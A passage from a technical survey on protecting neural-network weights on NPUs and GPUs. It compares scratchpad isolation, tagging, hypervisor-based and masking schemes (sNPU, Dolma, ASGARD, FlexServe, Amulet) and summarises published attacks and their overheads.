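| A task running alongside the victim's | Permission to use an NPU that runs several tasks at once, possibly also control of its driver | Argued only |
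| A task that runs after the victim's has ended or been interrupted | Permission to use the NPU; control of the operating system to choose the moment | Argued for NPUs, demonstrated on commercial GPUs |
| The CPU reading a scratchpad that has addresses in the CPU's own address space | Control of the kernel | Argued only |
| Traffic between the cores of an NPU | Control of the software that assigns tasks to cores | Argued only |
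| Debugging tools, firmware or physical access | An open debugging interface, control of the firmware, or the device itself | Demonstrated on other memories |

When several tasks run at once, software decides which lines of the scratchpad each may use, and ordinary NPU hardware doesn't enforce the decision. A compromised driver could let the attacker's task use lines that the victim's task is already using. The attacker could then copy each tile as it arrives. In the 16-tile example, this would yield the whole matrix instead of just the last tile.

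An attacker who runs after the victim can read only the data the victim left behind. *SESAME* (Banerjee, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2020) describes how this could work on a cloud accelerator. The attacker starts a computation without loading any data, so the accelerator uses the previous customer's. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) lists a real case on an integrated Intel GPU that didn't clear its registers and shared memory when it switched between programs.

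A malicious operating system can choose when the NPU switches tasks, but it may not be able to collect every tile. According to Feng and colleagues, NPUs on phone chips currently switch tasks only between operations, such as one matrix multiplication and the next. By then, later tiles have overwritten the earlier ones. An NPU that could switch after every tile would let the attacker collect them all.

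The CPU controls many NPUs through addresses that lead to the device instead of DRAM. On a chip whose scratchpad also has such addresses, a compromised kernel could map them and read the tiles directly. Naskar's Tessera design includes a rule against this. Wu and colleagues block the operating system from all the NPU's control addresses while a protected model is running on it.

Larger NPUs have several cores, which pass data to each other over a network on the chip. If one core computes a layer and another computes the next, the data are mostly activations, so intercepting them would reveal more about the user's input than about the weights. *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (2022), which presents a design for protected accelerators, requires isolated communication between cores for jobs that use several of them.

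Debugging tools can bypass protections that apply to ordinary programs. The Xilinx tool that Madabhushi and colleagues used gave them access to another program's data, but in DRAM. With physical access, an attacker can also target on-chip memory. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026) describes two such attacks on other chips:

- Voltboot supplies a steady voltage to one of the chip's power pins during a restart. The on-chip memory keeps its contents, and the attacker can read the CPU's cache and internal RAM afterwards.
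- UntrustZone uses the slight physical changes that stored data cause in memory cells. The attacker infers the old contents from the values the cells take when the power comes on.

Voltboot would at best recover the tiles that were in the scratchpad when the power went off. UntrustZone seems better suited to recovering a key that stays in one place than weights that are overwritten within a fraction of a millisecond.

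### Attacks on commercial NPUs

No one appears to have published a demonstration of reading another task's data from a commercial NPU's scratchpad. Feng and colleagues don't report trying it on their own prototype, and they cite LeftoverLocals as their real-world example. Manufacturers may have found and fixed such flaws without publishing them, and NPUs are harder to study than GPUs because their instruction sets are often secret.

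Researchers have also attacked commercial NPUs through their drivers. GitHub's *Fall of the machines* describes three flaws in the driver for Qualcomm's NPU that together let an untrusted app run its own code in the kernel of Samsung phones. Qualcomm has since fixed them. STAR Labs' more recent *(CVE-2025-23107) Samsung Exynos NPU Driver Out-of-Bounds Write via Undersized User Buffer* describes a driver that didn't properly check the size of a buffer an app supplied, so it could write past the end. STAR Labs rates the complexity of the attack as low.

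These flaws can give an app control of the kernel, and with it access to any weights in unprotected main memory. They also make it unwise to rely on the NPU's driver to keep tasks apart in the scratchpad.

Danduri and Machiry (2026), in *Speed Kills*, studied a different weakness, called a confused deputy. A malicious app uses the accelerator to access memory that the app itself may not touch, which works because the accelerator can't determine which addresses belong to whom. They examined seven accelerators, from Google, Nvidia, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip, and concluded that the attack was feasible on six. They put the number of affected devices at more than 100 million. The attack targets memory outside the accelerator rather than its scratchpad, but it suggests that many commercial accelerators lack adequate access checks.

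Other attacks use side channels, measuring the hardware from outside. In a 2024 paper, Kurian, Dubey, Yaman and Aysu report the first successful extraction of a model from Google's Edge TPU, a small NPU, by this method. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues used the same chip's electromagnetic emissions to recover the input data. Neither attack needs to read the scratchpad, so scratchpad isolation schemes wouldn't stop them.

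### Why encrypted main memory leaves tiles in plaintext

Designs such as TNPU and SeDA protect data in DRAM and on the wires leading to it, but decrypt the data as it enters the NPU, so the scratchpad holds plaintext.

A designer could keep the tiles encrypted in the scratchpad and decrypt them only on the way to the matrix unit, but this would take far more decryption hardware. The chip that Feng and colleagues simulated has ten NPU cores and runs at 1 GHz. If each core reads one 16-byte line of weights per clock cycle, together they read

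$$10 \times 16\ \text{bytes} \times 10^9\ \text{per second} = 160\ \text{GB/s},$$

which is ten times the 16 GB/s that the simulated DRAM can deliver. A weight may also pass from the scratchpad to the matrix unit many times after a single load from DRAM, and the hardware would have to decrypt it each time.

Leaving the tile in plaintext and controlling access to it adds less overhead than encrypting it. Feng and colleagues' sNPU controls access with three components. The Guarder checks the NPU's accesses to main memory, the Isolator protects the scratchpad and the traffic between cores, and the Monitor, a small program in the secure world, configures both.

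### The Guarder: checking whole transfers

Protecting the scratchpad would achieve little if an attacker's task could make the NPU fetch the same weights from DRAM. An IOMMU can prevent this, but it slows the NPU down because it checks data in small packets, typically 64 bytes, and must look up the address translation for each.

The Guarder exploits the regular way in which an NPU uses memory. A task needs only a few large blocks, which hold its inputs, weights and results, and it transfers them one tile at a time. The Guarder therefore works on whole transfers:

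1. The NPU requests a transfer and gives a virtual address and a size.
2. A translation register, which covers a whole tile, supplies the physical address.
3. A checking register holds the limits of a memory region and the permissions for it. The Guarder compares the request with them.
4. If the task has permission, the DMA engine splits the transfer into packets and carries it out.

A 4 KB tile takes one check instead of 64. In the simulations, the Guarder caused practically no slowdown and handled only about 5 percent as many translation requests as an IOMMU, which also saves energy. Only the secure world can set the registers.

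This efficiency depends on having few regions to check. Phones that use TrustZone normally keep sensitive data in a region reserved in advance, which a single register can describe. If the operating system scattered a model's pages across memory, the Guarder would need many more registers or would have to change them often. Danduri and Machiry propose on-demand checks for the confused-deputy problem and estimate a slowdown of about 15 percent, also in a simulator. The two figures come from different hardware and workloads, so they don't show which method is better.

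### The Isolator: one bit per line

The Isolator adds an ID bit to each scratchpad line and each NPU core, set to 1 for secure and 0 for non-secure. This is possible because a scratchpad line isn't tied to an address in main memory. The driver can put a tile in any free lines, and the bits record which lines are secure.

The rules depend on whether one core has the scratchpad to itself or shares it with others:

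| Scratchpad | Non-secure core, secure line | Secure core, non-secure line |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to one core | Can't read it; can overwrite it, which makes it non-secure | Can't read it; can overwrite it, which makes it secure |
| Shared by several cores | Can't read or write it | Can read or write it, which makes it secure |

A core's own scratchpad can hold lines with either ID because the core may run secure and non-secure tasks in turn. A non-secure task can overwrite a secure line without learning the old weights, because the write erases them. An attacker can only disrupt the secure task this way, not feed it false weights, because the new line is non-secure and the secure task can't read it.

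The secure world makes a shared line available to everyone again with a special instruction that changes the line's ID from 1 to 0. Feng and colleagues don't say whether this instruction also erases the line. If it doesn't, the secure world has to overwrite the line first. Otherwise the next non-secure task could read the tile, just as Madabhushi and colleagues' attacker read protected DRAM on a Xilinx board after the protection was lifted.

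A one-bit ID also can't separate two secure tasks. An identity-check model and a bank's fraud model would both have the ID 1, so the hardware would let either read the other's lines. In sNPU, the Monitor has to prevent this by checking that their areas of the scratchpad don't overlap. More bits would let the hardware distinguish more owners, but would take up more of the scratchpad.

### Traffic between cores

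The Isolator also checks the data that cores send each other. The network splits this data into packets, and the first part of each packet contains its route, for example four cores to the right and two up. The sending core adds its ID to this part, and the receiving core checks the ID before accepting the rest. A non-secure core rejects a packet from a secure one, so secret results can't reach an attacker's task. After the check, the connection is locked so that no other core can use it.

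The ID doesn't show whether the data went to the right secure core. Suppose a task is written for four cores in a square, and its program sends results from the bottom row to the top row. If a malicious driver assigns it four cores in a single row, the results go to two cores that don't belong to the task. The Monitor therefore compares the assigned layout with the one the task requires before loading the program.

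The check adds no delay because it happens while the first part of the packet is being processed. Cores could also exchange data through protected main memory, but in the simulations this took about three times as long. Sending the data directly with the ID check instead shortened the neural networks' total running time by almost 20 percent.

### The Monitor: a small trusted program

Moving the NPU's driver into the secure world is the simplest way to protect the NPU's software, but it would add a large program whose flaws could expose everything in that world. The driver for NVDLA, an open NPU design, has 631,063 lines of code. The Monitor has 12,854, of which 10,781 are for cryptography, 1,564 are for allocating memory and about 500 are for everything else.

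The ordinary driver and machine-learning software remain outside and prepare the tasks. For a secure task, the Monitor then does the following:

1. It allocates secure memory for the model, the input and the results, and checks that the task's scratchpad lines don't overlap with another secure task's.
2. It decrypts the model and compares a fingerprint of the task's code with the one the developer expects.
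3. It checks the layout of the cores.
4. It sets the cores' IDs and the Guarder's registers, and loads the task.

The fingerprint check matters because the Isolator can't stop a secure task from leaking its own data. An attacker who could alter the task's program might make it write the weights to ordinary memory. The check also lets Feng and colleagues exclude the compiler from the trusted software, provided the developer has verified the compiled program.

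Non-secure tasks don't go through the Monitor. The hardware prevents them from reading secure lines, so ordinary apps don't have to wait for software checks.

### Clearing or partitioning instead

Clearing the scratchpad before each switch would need no IDs. But an interrupted task still needs its data, so the NPU would have to save it to protected memory and reload it later. At 16 GB/s, moving one core's full 256 KB scratchpad takes about 16 microseconds each way, even if no other core is using the DRAM. As with Tessera, clearing the memory is only part of the overhead.

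Feng and colleagues tested clearing the scratchpad at three intervals. Clearing after every tile slowed the networks by about 25 percent. Clearing after every layer or every five layers slowed them only slightly, but an urgent task had to wait longer. Clearing also can't protect tasks that use the scratchpad at the same time, and it fails if the attacker's task runs before the clearing command, which was also the problem with the Mesa driver for AMD's GPUs.

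The other alternative is to divide the scratchpad into a secure and a non-secure part. Feng and colleagues ran three pairs of networks, reserving a quarter, half or three quarters of the scratchpad for the secure network in each pair. The speed of MobileNet and YOLO-lite, two small image networks, hardly depended on their share. AlexNet, an older image network, and the language model BERT slowed down a lot when they had too little, so no fixed division suited every pair.

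With IDs, the driver can choose a different division for each pair. In the comparison, it used the division with the shortest total running time, which favours sNPU. A malicious driver could choose a bad division to slow the secure task down, but this wouldn't reveal any weights.

Sesame, designed by Banerjee and colleagues, is a compromise between the two. It divides the scratchpad into 16 KB regions and records which customer owns each. The hardware checks the owner on every access and clears a region when the customer's job ends. Within a job, the compiler adds clearing commands only at the end of each layer, because one tile can safely overwrite another from the same model. Banerjee and colleagues built a working FPGA prototype for up to four customers. Its slowdown ranged from about 4 to 35 percent, which includes the overhead of defences against side channels.

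### What the sNPU prototype shows

Feng and colleagues added sNPU to Gemmini, an open design for a matrix accelerator, and simulated the chip on FPGAs, clock cycle by clock cycle. The simulated chip ran the neural networks GoogleNet, AlexNet, YOLO-lite, MobileNet, ResNet and BERT.

The main result is that the overhead of checking memory accesses fell from up to 20 percent to about zero. The 20 percent applies to an IOMMU with very little storage for address translations. The improvement over an IOMMU with more of this storage is about half as large.

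The extra hardware is also small. A line for inputs or weights has 128 bits, so one more bit adds

$$\frac{1}{128} \approx 0.8\ \text{percent}.$$

This agrees with the increase of about 1 percent in memory that they found on the FPGA. The additional logic was negligible.

The measurements leave out the time to copy a task and decrypt its model, because a device can do this in advance. None of the six networks is close to the size of a language model with billions of weights. The results are good evidence that the checks add little overhead, but they don't show how long a large protected model would take to start.

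sNPU's threat model covers a kernel-level attacker who tries to reach the weights through the NPU. It excludes side channels and physical attacks, so a device that an attacker can open also needs encrypted DRAM. It assumes that the secure world and the firmware monitor have no exploitable flaws.

sNPU's main advantage is that secure and ordinary tasks can use the NPU at the same time. Wang and colleagues switch the whole NPU between them instead, and wait for the ordinary task to finish before they give the NPU access to secure memory. This needs no change to the NPU's hardware, so it can work on existing chips.

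### Tags that follow the data

sNPU prevents an attacker's task from reading a secret line. ElAtali, Jekel and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Oblivious ML Accelerators using Hardware Security Extensions*, take a different approach with a design called Dolma. A program may compute with secret data, but the hardware marks every result as secret too and prevents the program from revealing it.

Dolma also builds on Gemmini. It was designed for customers who send private data to a server they don't trust, and it assumes that an attacker controls all of the server's software, including the operating system. In the attack ElAtali and colleagues want to prevent, the operating system waits until a program has loaded secret data into the scratchpad, then switches to another program that reads it.

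Each row of the scratchpad has a tag. Zero means that the row isn't secret, and any other number identifies the owner. The tag stays with the row when the operating system switches programs. Gemmini computes

$$C = AB + D,$$

where $B$ usually holds the weights, $A$ the inputs and $D$ numbers to add. Before it computes a row of $C$, Dolma compares the tags of the rows that go into it. If all are zero, the result's tag is zero. If one or more rows have the same non-zero tag, the result gets that tag. If two rows have different non-zero tags, the operation stops.

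The hardware combines the tags with an OR operation, which sets each bit that is 1 in any of them. It has to check for different owners first, because combining tags 3 (binary 011) and 4 (100) would give 7 (111), and the result would belong to an unrelated third customer.

A modified CPU called BliMe enforces the rest of the rules. Software can't use tagged data as a memory address, base a decision on it or send it to an untrusted device. These restrictions also block timing attacks in which a program's speed or memory accesses depend on a secret. Only one instruction can remove a tag, and it encrypts the data for their owner in the same step.

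ElAtali and colleagues ran the image network ResNet-50 on an FPGA with three sizes of Gemmini. Dolma slowed it by 5.6 percent on average, and by 4.4 percent on the largest version. They attribute most of the delay to BliMe, which fetches tags from main memory along with the data. Dolma also increased the largest version's use of FPGA resources by 16.7 percent and, by the design software's estimate, its power use by 16.5 percent. Dolma thus adds considerably more overhead than sNPU's single bit, but it needs no trusted software and covers timing attacks, which sNPU excludes.

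The Dolma paper also provides a machine-checked proof that a simplified accelerator following these rules doesn't leak tagged data. The proof covers a mathematical model, so a mistake in the actual circuit could still cause a leak. Like sNPU, Dolma doesn't protect against attacks that need intrusive physical access.

### One secret tile under each scheme

Suppose a scratchpad holds 256 KB, divided into 16,384 lines of 16 bytes. A protected task has loaded a secret tile of 64 by 64 weights at one byte each, which fills 4 KB, or 256 lines. The operating system interrupts the task and starts the attacker's program, which tries to read the tile.

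| Scheme | What the attacker gets | What happens to the tile | Lines other tasks can use without destroying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | The whole tile | Stays until something overwrites it | 16,128 |
| Clearing | Zeros, if clearing comes first | Moves to protected memory and back | 16,384 |
| Two equal parts | Nothing | Stays in the secure part | 8,192 |
| Sesame's regions | Nothing | Stays in a 16 KB region | 15,360 |
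| sNPU | Nothing | Stays in lines with the ID 1 | 16,128 |
| Dolma | Tagged results that can't leave in plaintext | Stays in rows with the owner's tag | 16,128 |

Under sNPU, the attacker's core has the ID 0, so it can't read any of the 256 lines. If the scratchpad belongs to that core alone, the attacker can overwrite a line, which then also gets the ID 0. When the protected task resumes, it can't read that line and has to load that part of the tile again.

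Suppose the tile has the tag 7 under Dolma. The attacker can multiply it by an identity matrix to get an exact copy of the weights, but every row of the copy also has the tag 7. If the attacker's program tries to send the copy over the internet, the CPU stops it. If the program uses the export instruction, the data come out encrypted with a key that only the tile's owner has.

The same rule makes Dolma awkward for protecting a developer's weights from a customer. If the weights have tag 7 and the customer's photo has tag 3, the first multiplication stops because the owners differ. If the photo has no tag, the multiplication works, but the answer gets tag 7 and only the developer can decrypt it. ElAtali and colleagues' example avoids this because only the customer's data are secret and the model has no tag. To protect both, Dolma would need another rule to release the answer to the customer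 without releasing the weights. In sNPU, the weights and the photo can both be in the secure world, and the protected task can return just the answer.

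## Phones: keeping the operating system out of the model's memory and the NPU

sNPU and Dolma both need an NPU with new hardware. On existing phones, the obvious place for a secret model is TrustZone's secure world. But the NPU normally belongs to the normal world. Its driver runs in the ordinary kernel, and the small operating system in the secure world can't run that driver without extensive changes.

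This leaves a developer with two poor options. One is to run the model on the CPU inside the secure world. When Wu and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B and a 128-token prompt, computing the first token of the answer took 30 seconds, compared with 1.9 seconds on the NPU. The other is to use the NPU and keep the weights in memory that it can read but that is controlled by a kernel that may be compromised.

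The secure world's limited memory is another obstacle. *ASGARD*, by Moon, Kim and colleagues, gives its typical size as 10 to 32 MB, which the phone sets aside at startup. Enlarging it on demand is slow because TrustZone can protect only a few contiguous regions, so the kernel first has to move other data out of the way. On Wu and colleagues' 16 GB test board, with half the memory in use, this took 6.4 seconds for 8 GB, compared with 0.6 seconds for an ordinary allocation of scattered pages.

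### ASGARD: a virtual machine with its own NPU

ASGARD, which Moon and colleagues presented in February 2025, runs the model in a virtual machine beside Android instead of in the secure world. The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel, so the manufacturer's NPU driver works there unchanged. ASGARD builds on pKVM, the Android hypervisor that uses a second set of page tables to hide pages from the ordinary kernel.

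The same page tables can hide the NPU's control registers, which also have memory addresses. If the hypervisor removes those addresses from Android's tables, Android can't command the NPU. ASGARD works as follows:

1. During startup, before an attacker can run any code, the hypervisor takes control of the IOMMUs, their tables and the switch that resets the NPU.
2. The virtual machine starts, provided that the model's developer has signed its software. It proves its identity to the developer and receives the model. On later starts, it decrypts a copy from the phone's storage.
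3. The virtual machine requests the NPU. The hypervisor gives it the control registers and sets the IOMMUs so that the NPU, but no other device, can reach the virtual machine's memory.
4. When the virtual machine releases the NPU, the hypervisor removes this access and resets the NPU before anyone else can use it.

Android still manages the phone's resources and can take back the memory or the NPU at any time. The hypervisor wipes the pages before it returns them.

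Moon and colleagues built ASGARD on the RK3588S, a Rockchip Arm chip with an NPU, and ran six networks on it. Much of the slowdown came from operations that the NPU doesn't support. The NPU passes these to the CPU by sending an interrupt, a signal that goes to Android first. The CPU therefore has to leave the virtual machine and return to it, which made delivering an interrupt 3.7 times slower. The researchers reduced the number of exits by grouping the unsupported operations.

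| Network | Exits before and after grouping | Slowdown before grouping | Slowdown after grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 (images) | 1, 1 | 1.39% | No change |
| InceptionV3 (images) | 10, 10 | 2.62% | No change |
| SSD-MobileNetV1 (object detection) | 13, 2 | 3.47% | −1.36% |
| SSD-InceptionV2 (object detection) | 18, 10 | 2.11% | 0.85% |
| Lite Transformer encoder (text) | 26, 16 | 15.16% | 6.07% |
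| Lite Transformer decoder (text) | 38, 20 | 33.88% | 3.26% |

The negative figure means the protected network ran slightly faster than the unprotected one. Protection itself doesn't speed anything up, and grouping the operations would probably help the unprotected network too. All six networks are also small. The four with reported memory use needed between 4 and 55 MB, and the text models processed only 16 tokens. The results are good evidence for the kind of network that recognises faces or objects, but not for a language model of several gigabytes.

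### What ASGARD has to trust

The hypervisor had 12,000 lines of code before ASGARD, which adds about 2,000 for an IOMMU driver and 200 for assigning the NPU. Leaving the IOMMU's power and clock controls to Android avoided adding up to 13,000 more lines. Android can therefore switch the IOMMU off, but on this chip that also switches off the NPU behind it, so an attacker gains nothing. Leaving these controls to Android would be unsafe on a chip that powered the two separately.

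The software inside the virtual machine must also be trusted because it handles plaintext weights. It includes the manufacturer's closed-source NPU software. Moon and colleagues cut the software's total size from 28 to 17.4 MB, but the secure-world operating systems they compare it with are only 0.2 to 1.5 MB.

ASGARD also relies on the firmware monitor and the whole secure world, since both can read the virtual machine's memory. It doesn't encrypt DRAM or protect against physical attacks. Arm's CCA, an extension for newer processors, would encrypt the memory and prevent the secure world from reading it.

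Android's control of interrupts leaves another gap. A compromised kernel could signal that the NPU had finished when it hadn't, and the next operation would use incomplete results. If an attacker could force those results to be all ones, a multiplication would output its weights. Moon and colleagues think extracting a model this way would be difficult, because the weights would still have to pass through the remaining layers. They suggest having the hypervisor check that interrupts are genuine.

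Moon and colleagues protected the on-chip memory by switching off the Rockchip NPU's optional use of SRAM. The reset clears the NPU's registers, and releasing the NPU takes less than 0.04 milliseconds in total. They don't discuss other buffers inside the NPU, and they report no attempt to read leftover data after a reset. Some NPUs, such as the one in the Snapdragon 8 Elite, can't work without their scratchpad, so the hypervisor would need a reliable way to erase it at every switch.

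### FlexServe: lending the NPU to the secure world

Wu and colleagues see two drawbacks in using a virtual machine. The virtual machine's kernel and other software take up memory, and the second set of page tables slows ordinary apps even when no protected model is running. Their design, FlexServe, runs the model in the secure world but uses a hypervisor to lend it ordinary memory pages and the NPU. Android chooses which pages to lend and when to reclaim them, but can't read them while they are on loan. The pages can be scattered, so lending 8 GB takes 0.57 seconds instead of 6.4.

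The NPU serves either the normal world or the secure world, never both at once. A switch to protected mode and back goes like this:

1. The hypervisor removes the NPU's control registers from the ordinary kernel's second set of page tables, so the kernel can no longer command the NPU.
2. The hypervisor moves the NPU driver into a sandbox. This is a separate set of page tables that contains the driver's code and data and the control registers. The kernel loses access to all of them.
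3. The hypervisor changes the SMMU's tables so that the NPU can reach only protected pages. Other devices can't reach those pages.
4. The secure world calls the driver in the sandbox, which starts jobs on the NPU.
5. To switch back, the hypervisor returns the registers and the driver to the kernel and limits the NPU to unprotected pages.

Changing modes takes 0.21 milliseconds. Setting up the SMMU's tables for 8 GB takes 0.44 seconds, about as long as without protection.

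Before FlexServe returns pages of main memory to Android, it overwrites any weights in them with zeros, but Wu and colleagues don't describe it erasing the NPU. They argue that old data in the driver can't affect a protected job, because starting a job doesn't depend on earlier ones. This argument covers data entering protected mode but not data left behind afterwards. If a tile is still in on-chip memory after step 5, nothing in the published design stops an ordinary task from reading it.

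The driver makes this gap more serious. Until the switch, it is part of a kernel that an attacker may control, and Wu and colleagues don't describe checking its code before it enters the sandbox. An altered driver could make the NPU copy weights, but only to other protected pages, which FlexServe erases before Android gets them. The driver might get around this restriction by using on-chip memory. Resetting the NPU at every switch, as ASGARD does, could close the gap while adding little time.

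Wu and colleagues trust about 4,500 lines of hypervisor and firmware code, an 8,300-line inference program and the rest of the secure world, but not the driver. FlexServe's threat model, like ASGARD's, excludes physical attacks and side channels. If an ordinary app sends the prompts, a compromised kernel can read the conversation, but the weights stay protected.

### Switching the protection off

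The second set of page tables slowed ordinary programs by 2.46 percent on average in Wu and colleagues' tests. To avoid this, FlexServe switches the tables off when no protected task has run for some time. A compromised kernel could alter the hypervisor while they are off, so the firmware keeps a hash, or fingerprint, of the hypervisor's code and data. The firmware checks the hypervisor against this hash before switching the protection on again. The check and the switch together take about 3 milliseconds.

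This check doesn't protect any weights still in memory. FlexServe keeps weights in protected pages between requests to save loading time, and the kernel could read those pages once the tables are off. FlexServe would have to erase the weights first, but Wu and colleagues don't mention this step.

### How fast FlexServe is

Wu and colleagues tested FlexServe on a development board with language models of 1.7 to 8 billion weights at 8 bits each. They mainly measured the time to the first token, which is how long a user waits for an answer to begin. They compared FlexServe with two protected systems of their own. One ran the model in the secure world on the CPU alone. The other could also use the NPU and load one layer while computing another, but it still needed contiguous memory.

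| Test | Speed-up over the CPU-only system | Speed-up over the improved system |
|---|---|---|
| One model, nothing kept in memory | 7.15 times on average | 1.85 times on average |
| Several models, 4 GB kept in memory | 8.84 times on average | 2.53 times at most |
| Assistant tasks that use one or more models | 14.15 times on average | 2.94 times on average |

The average speed-ups in the abstract, 10.05 and 2.44 times, are exactly the averages of the three figures in each column, although the text calls the 2.53 a maximum. FlexServe's advantage also depends on how full the memory is. By default, the researchers filled 8 of the board's 16 GB before each test. With no other programs taking up memory, FlexServe was about as fast as the improved system.

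After the first token, a protected model generated tokens 3 percent more slowly on average than an unprotected model on the same NPU, and 6.3 percent more slowly at worst. This is the best evidence that a phone can protect a language model without making it slow. The time to the first token is harder to reduce, because just reading 8 GB from storage took 3.3 seconds. Wu and colleagues didn't measure ASGARD or Wang and colleagues' TZ-LLM, so the speed-ups don't show how FlexServe compares with either.

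### Protecting only part of the model

ASGARD and FlexServe both keep Android away from the NPU while it processes the weights. A simpler approach is to leave the NPU or GPU under Android's control but give that processor only part of the model. The TEE keeps the rest and runs it on the CPU. This works only if the exposed part helps an attacker no more than querying the finished model would.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, tested this assumption. They sorted ten published designs into five groups and attacked one from each:

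| Design | What the TEE protected in the test |
|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | The last layer |
| Serdab | The first four layers |
| Magnitude | The 1 percent of weights furthest from zero, and the ReLU steps |
| SOTER | A random 20 percent of the layers; the other layers' weights were multiplied by a hidden number |
| ShadowNet | The ReLU steps; the weights outside the TEE were scrambled |

The attacker starts with a public model like the one the developer probably started from, and adds whatever the exposed weights reveal. The attacker then sends the protected model fewer than 1 percent as many inputs as it was trained on, and trains the copy on the answers.

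The resulting copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies made with queries alone. Copies made with the whole model exposed were 4.24 times as accurate, so an attacker facing any of the five designs still got roughly 89 to 92 percent of the accuracy available with no protection. The copies can do much of what the original model does, though they don't necessarily contain its hidden weights.

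Zhang and colleagues blame developers' usual practice of taking a public model, training it further on private data and only then deciding which layers to hide. By then, the private training has changed weights throughout the model. Hiding more layers helps, but the number needed varied so much between models and data sets that a developer would have to test each case. The attack should be less effective against a model trained from scratch, because no similar public model would be available.

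These designs don't protect weights in on-chip memory either, except those of layers that never leave the TEE. An attacker who controls the kernel can read the exposed weights from main memory anyway.

### Replies to the attack

TEESlice, designed by Zhang and colleagues, separates the private parts of the model before training instead of after. The developer leaves the public model unchanged, adds small private parts and trains only those. The private parts stay in the TEE. The weights outside it are already public, so reading them reveals nothing new. The researchers found TEESlice as secure as keeping the whole model in the TEE, with less than a tenth of the overhead of the earlier designs.

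They also report no loss of accuracy, but a later test gave mixed results. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that ResNet-18's accuracy with TEESlice fell from 95.3 to 93.5 percent on one set of photos and from 74.7 to 71.5 percent on another, while AlexNet's improved on both. Applying TEESlice to a finished model also requires retraining. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), who designed *VECODI* for microcontrollers, object that partial protection puts inference code inside the TEE, where a bug could endanger everything else there.

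Other researchers leave all the weights outside the TEE but scramble them. Simple scrambling is easy to undo. SOTER, for example, multiplies weights by a hidden number, so the pair (0.5, −1) might become (1.5, −3), but the second number is still −2 times the first. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) describes how the developers of another design, GroupCover, exploited this weakness. Further training usually changes a public model's weights only slightly, so an attacker can match scrambled weights to their public counterparts by comparing these ratios.

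Scrambling only a few important weights doesn't work well either. When an attacker sorts the weights by size, the altered ones stand out from an otherwise smooth curve, and the attacker can retrain just those.

Zheng and colleagues propose subtracting a secret mixture of random filters from each filter (a small block of weights in an image network). They then add decoy filters and shuffle the order. But to save time, they subtract the same mixture $S$ from every filter in a layer, which leaves the difference between any two filters unchanged:

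$$(W_1 - S) - (W_2 - S) = W_1 - W_2$$

An attacker would still have to identify the decoys and undo the shuffling, but the layer isn't fully hidden. The paper also appears unfinished, since its claim of 16 percent less overhead still has a note beside it about filling in the real number.

### Amulet: computing with masked weights

Amulet, by Mao and colleagues, masks every layer by mixing its weights with random numbers. The TEE does this once and puts the masked weights in ordinary memory, where the GPU can use them. For an input $X$ and a layer with weights $W$, the TEE chooses random invertible matrices $P$, $Q_0$ and $Q_1$:

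$$\tilde{X} = P X Q_0, \qquad \tilde{W} = Q_0^{-1} W^{T} Q_1, \qquad \tilde{X}\tilde{W} = P\,(X W^{T})\,Q_1$$

$W^T$ is $W$ with its rows and columns exchanged. $Q_0$ and its inverse cancel out when the GPU multiplies, which leaves the correct result between two masks. For example, take the input (1, 2) and these matrices, with whole numbers as masks to keep the arithmetic simple:

$$W^{T} = \begin{pmatrix}0.1 & 0.3\\ -0.2 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}, \quad Q_0 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \quad Q_1 = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \quad P = 2$$

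Without masks, the layer's output would be (−0.3, 1.5). With them, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The TEE computes the masked weights:

$$\tilde{W} = \begin{pmatrix}0.3 & -0.3\\ 0.2 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

2. The TEE masks the input, which becomes (2, 6).
3. The GPU multiplies (2, 6) by $\tilde{W}$ and gets (1.8, 3.0).
4. The TEE divides by 2 and multiplies by the inverse of $Q_1$, which gives (−0.3, 1.5).

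In a larger network, step 4 comes only after the last layer. The next layer's masked weights begin with the inverse of $Q_1$, so the masks cancel out as the GPU computes. The GPU needs to exchange data with the TEE only twice per inference, once for the input and once for the result.

An attacker who chooses the inputs could compare them with their masked versions to work out $Q_0$. The TEE therefore subtracts fresh random numbers from each input before masking it. The GPU later adds back a masked correction that the TEE prepared.

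ReLU needs a different method, because setting negative numbers to zero gives the wrong result if the numbers are mixed together. Amulet temporarily replaces the mixing with shuffling and multiplication by positive numbers. For instance, multiplying −0.3 by 0.5 gives −0.15, which is still negative, so the GPU correctly sets it to zero. GPT-2 uses a smoother function, GELU, which doesn't allow this scaling, so Amulet shuffles the true values among decoys instead.

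### Does masking leak anything?

Mao and colleagues claim to prove that the masked data contain no information about the weights. If they are right, an attacker would learn only what anyone could learn by querying the model.

The claim is too strong because Amulet draws its masks from a fixed range, between −1 and 1, so the size of the masked weights gives a clue to the size of the originals. If every weight in a layer doubles, so does every masked weight, and a layer of zeros is still all zeros after masking. According to the proof, the GPU also gets no information about the values that enter ReLU, but it has to set the negative ones to zero, which reveals how many there are.

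None of this is a working attack, and Amulet's masks hide far more than multiplication by a single number does. But the evaluation covers only speed, accuracy, preparation time and storage, and doesn't test whether the masks can be broken. The history of earlier scrambling schemes is a reason to wait until independent researchers have tried to break Amulet before relying on it.

### What Amulet costs

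In tests on 12 networks, from AlexNet to the largest version of GPT-2, inference with Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as on an unprotected GPU, and about 2.9 times as long for the GPT-2 models. Running a network entirely inside the TEE took eight to nine times as long as Amulet. The predicted class was the same as without protection in every test.

The latency figures don't include the time needed to prepare fresh masks, which Amulet needs for every inference. This took less than 0.01 seconds for three image networks but about 0.7 seconds for BERT and the smallest GPT-2. A device can prepare masks while it is idle, but a chatbot that needed a new set for every token would soon use up its supply. Masked models also take up more storage, with ResNet-18 growing by 32 percent and ResNet-152 tripling from 223 to 677 MB.

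Amulet's only trusted component is the TEE. An attacker who controls the operating system, the GPU and its driver still sees only masked data. The masking also protects the weights in on-chip memory, so there is no need to clear that memory or check who reads it. A program like the LeftoverLocals listener would find only masked tiles there. In ASGARD and FlexServe, by contrast, the NPU holds plaintext weights while it computes.

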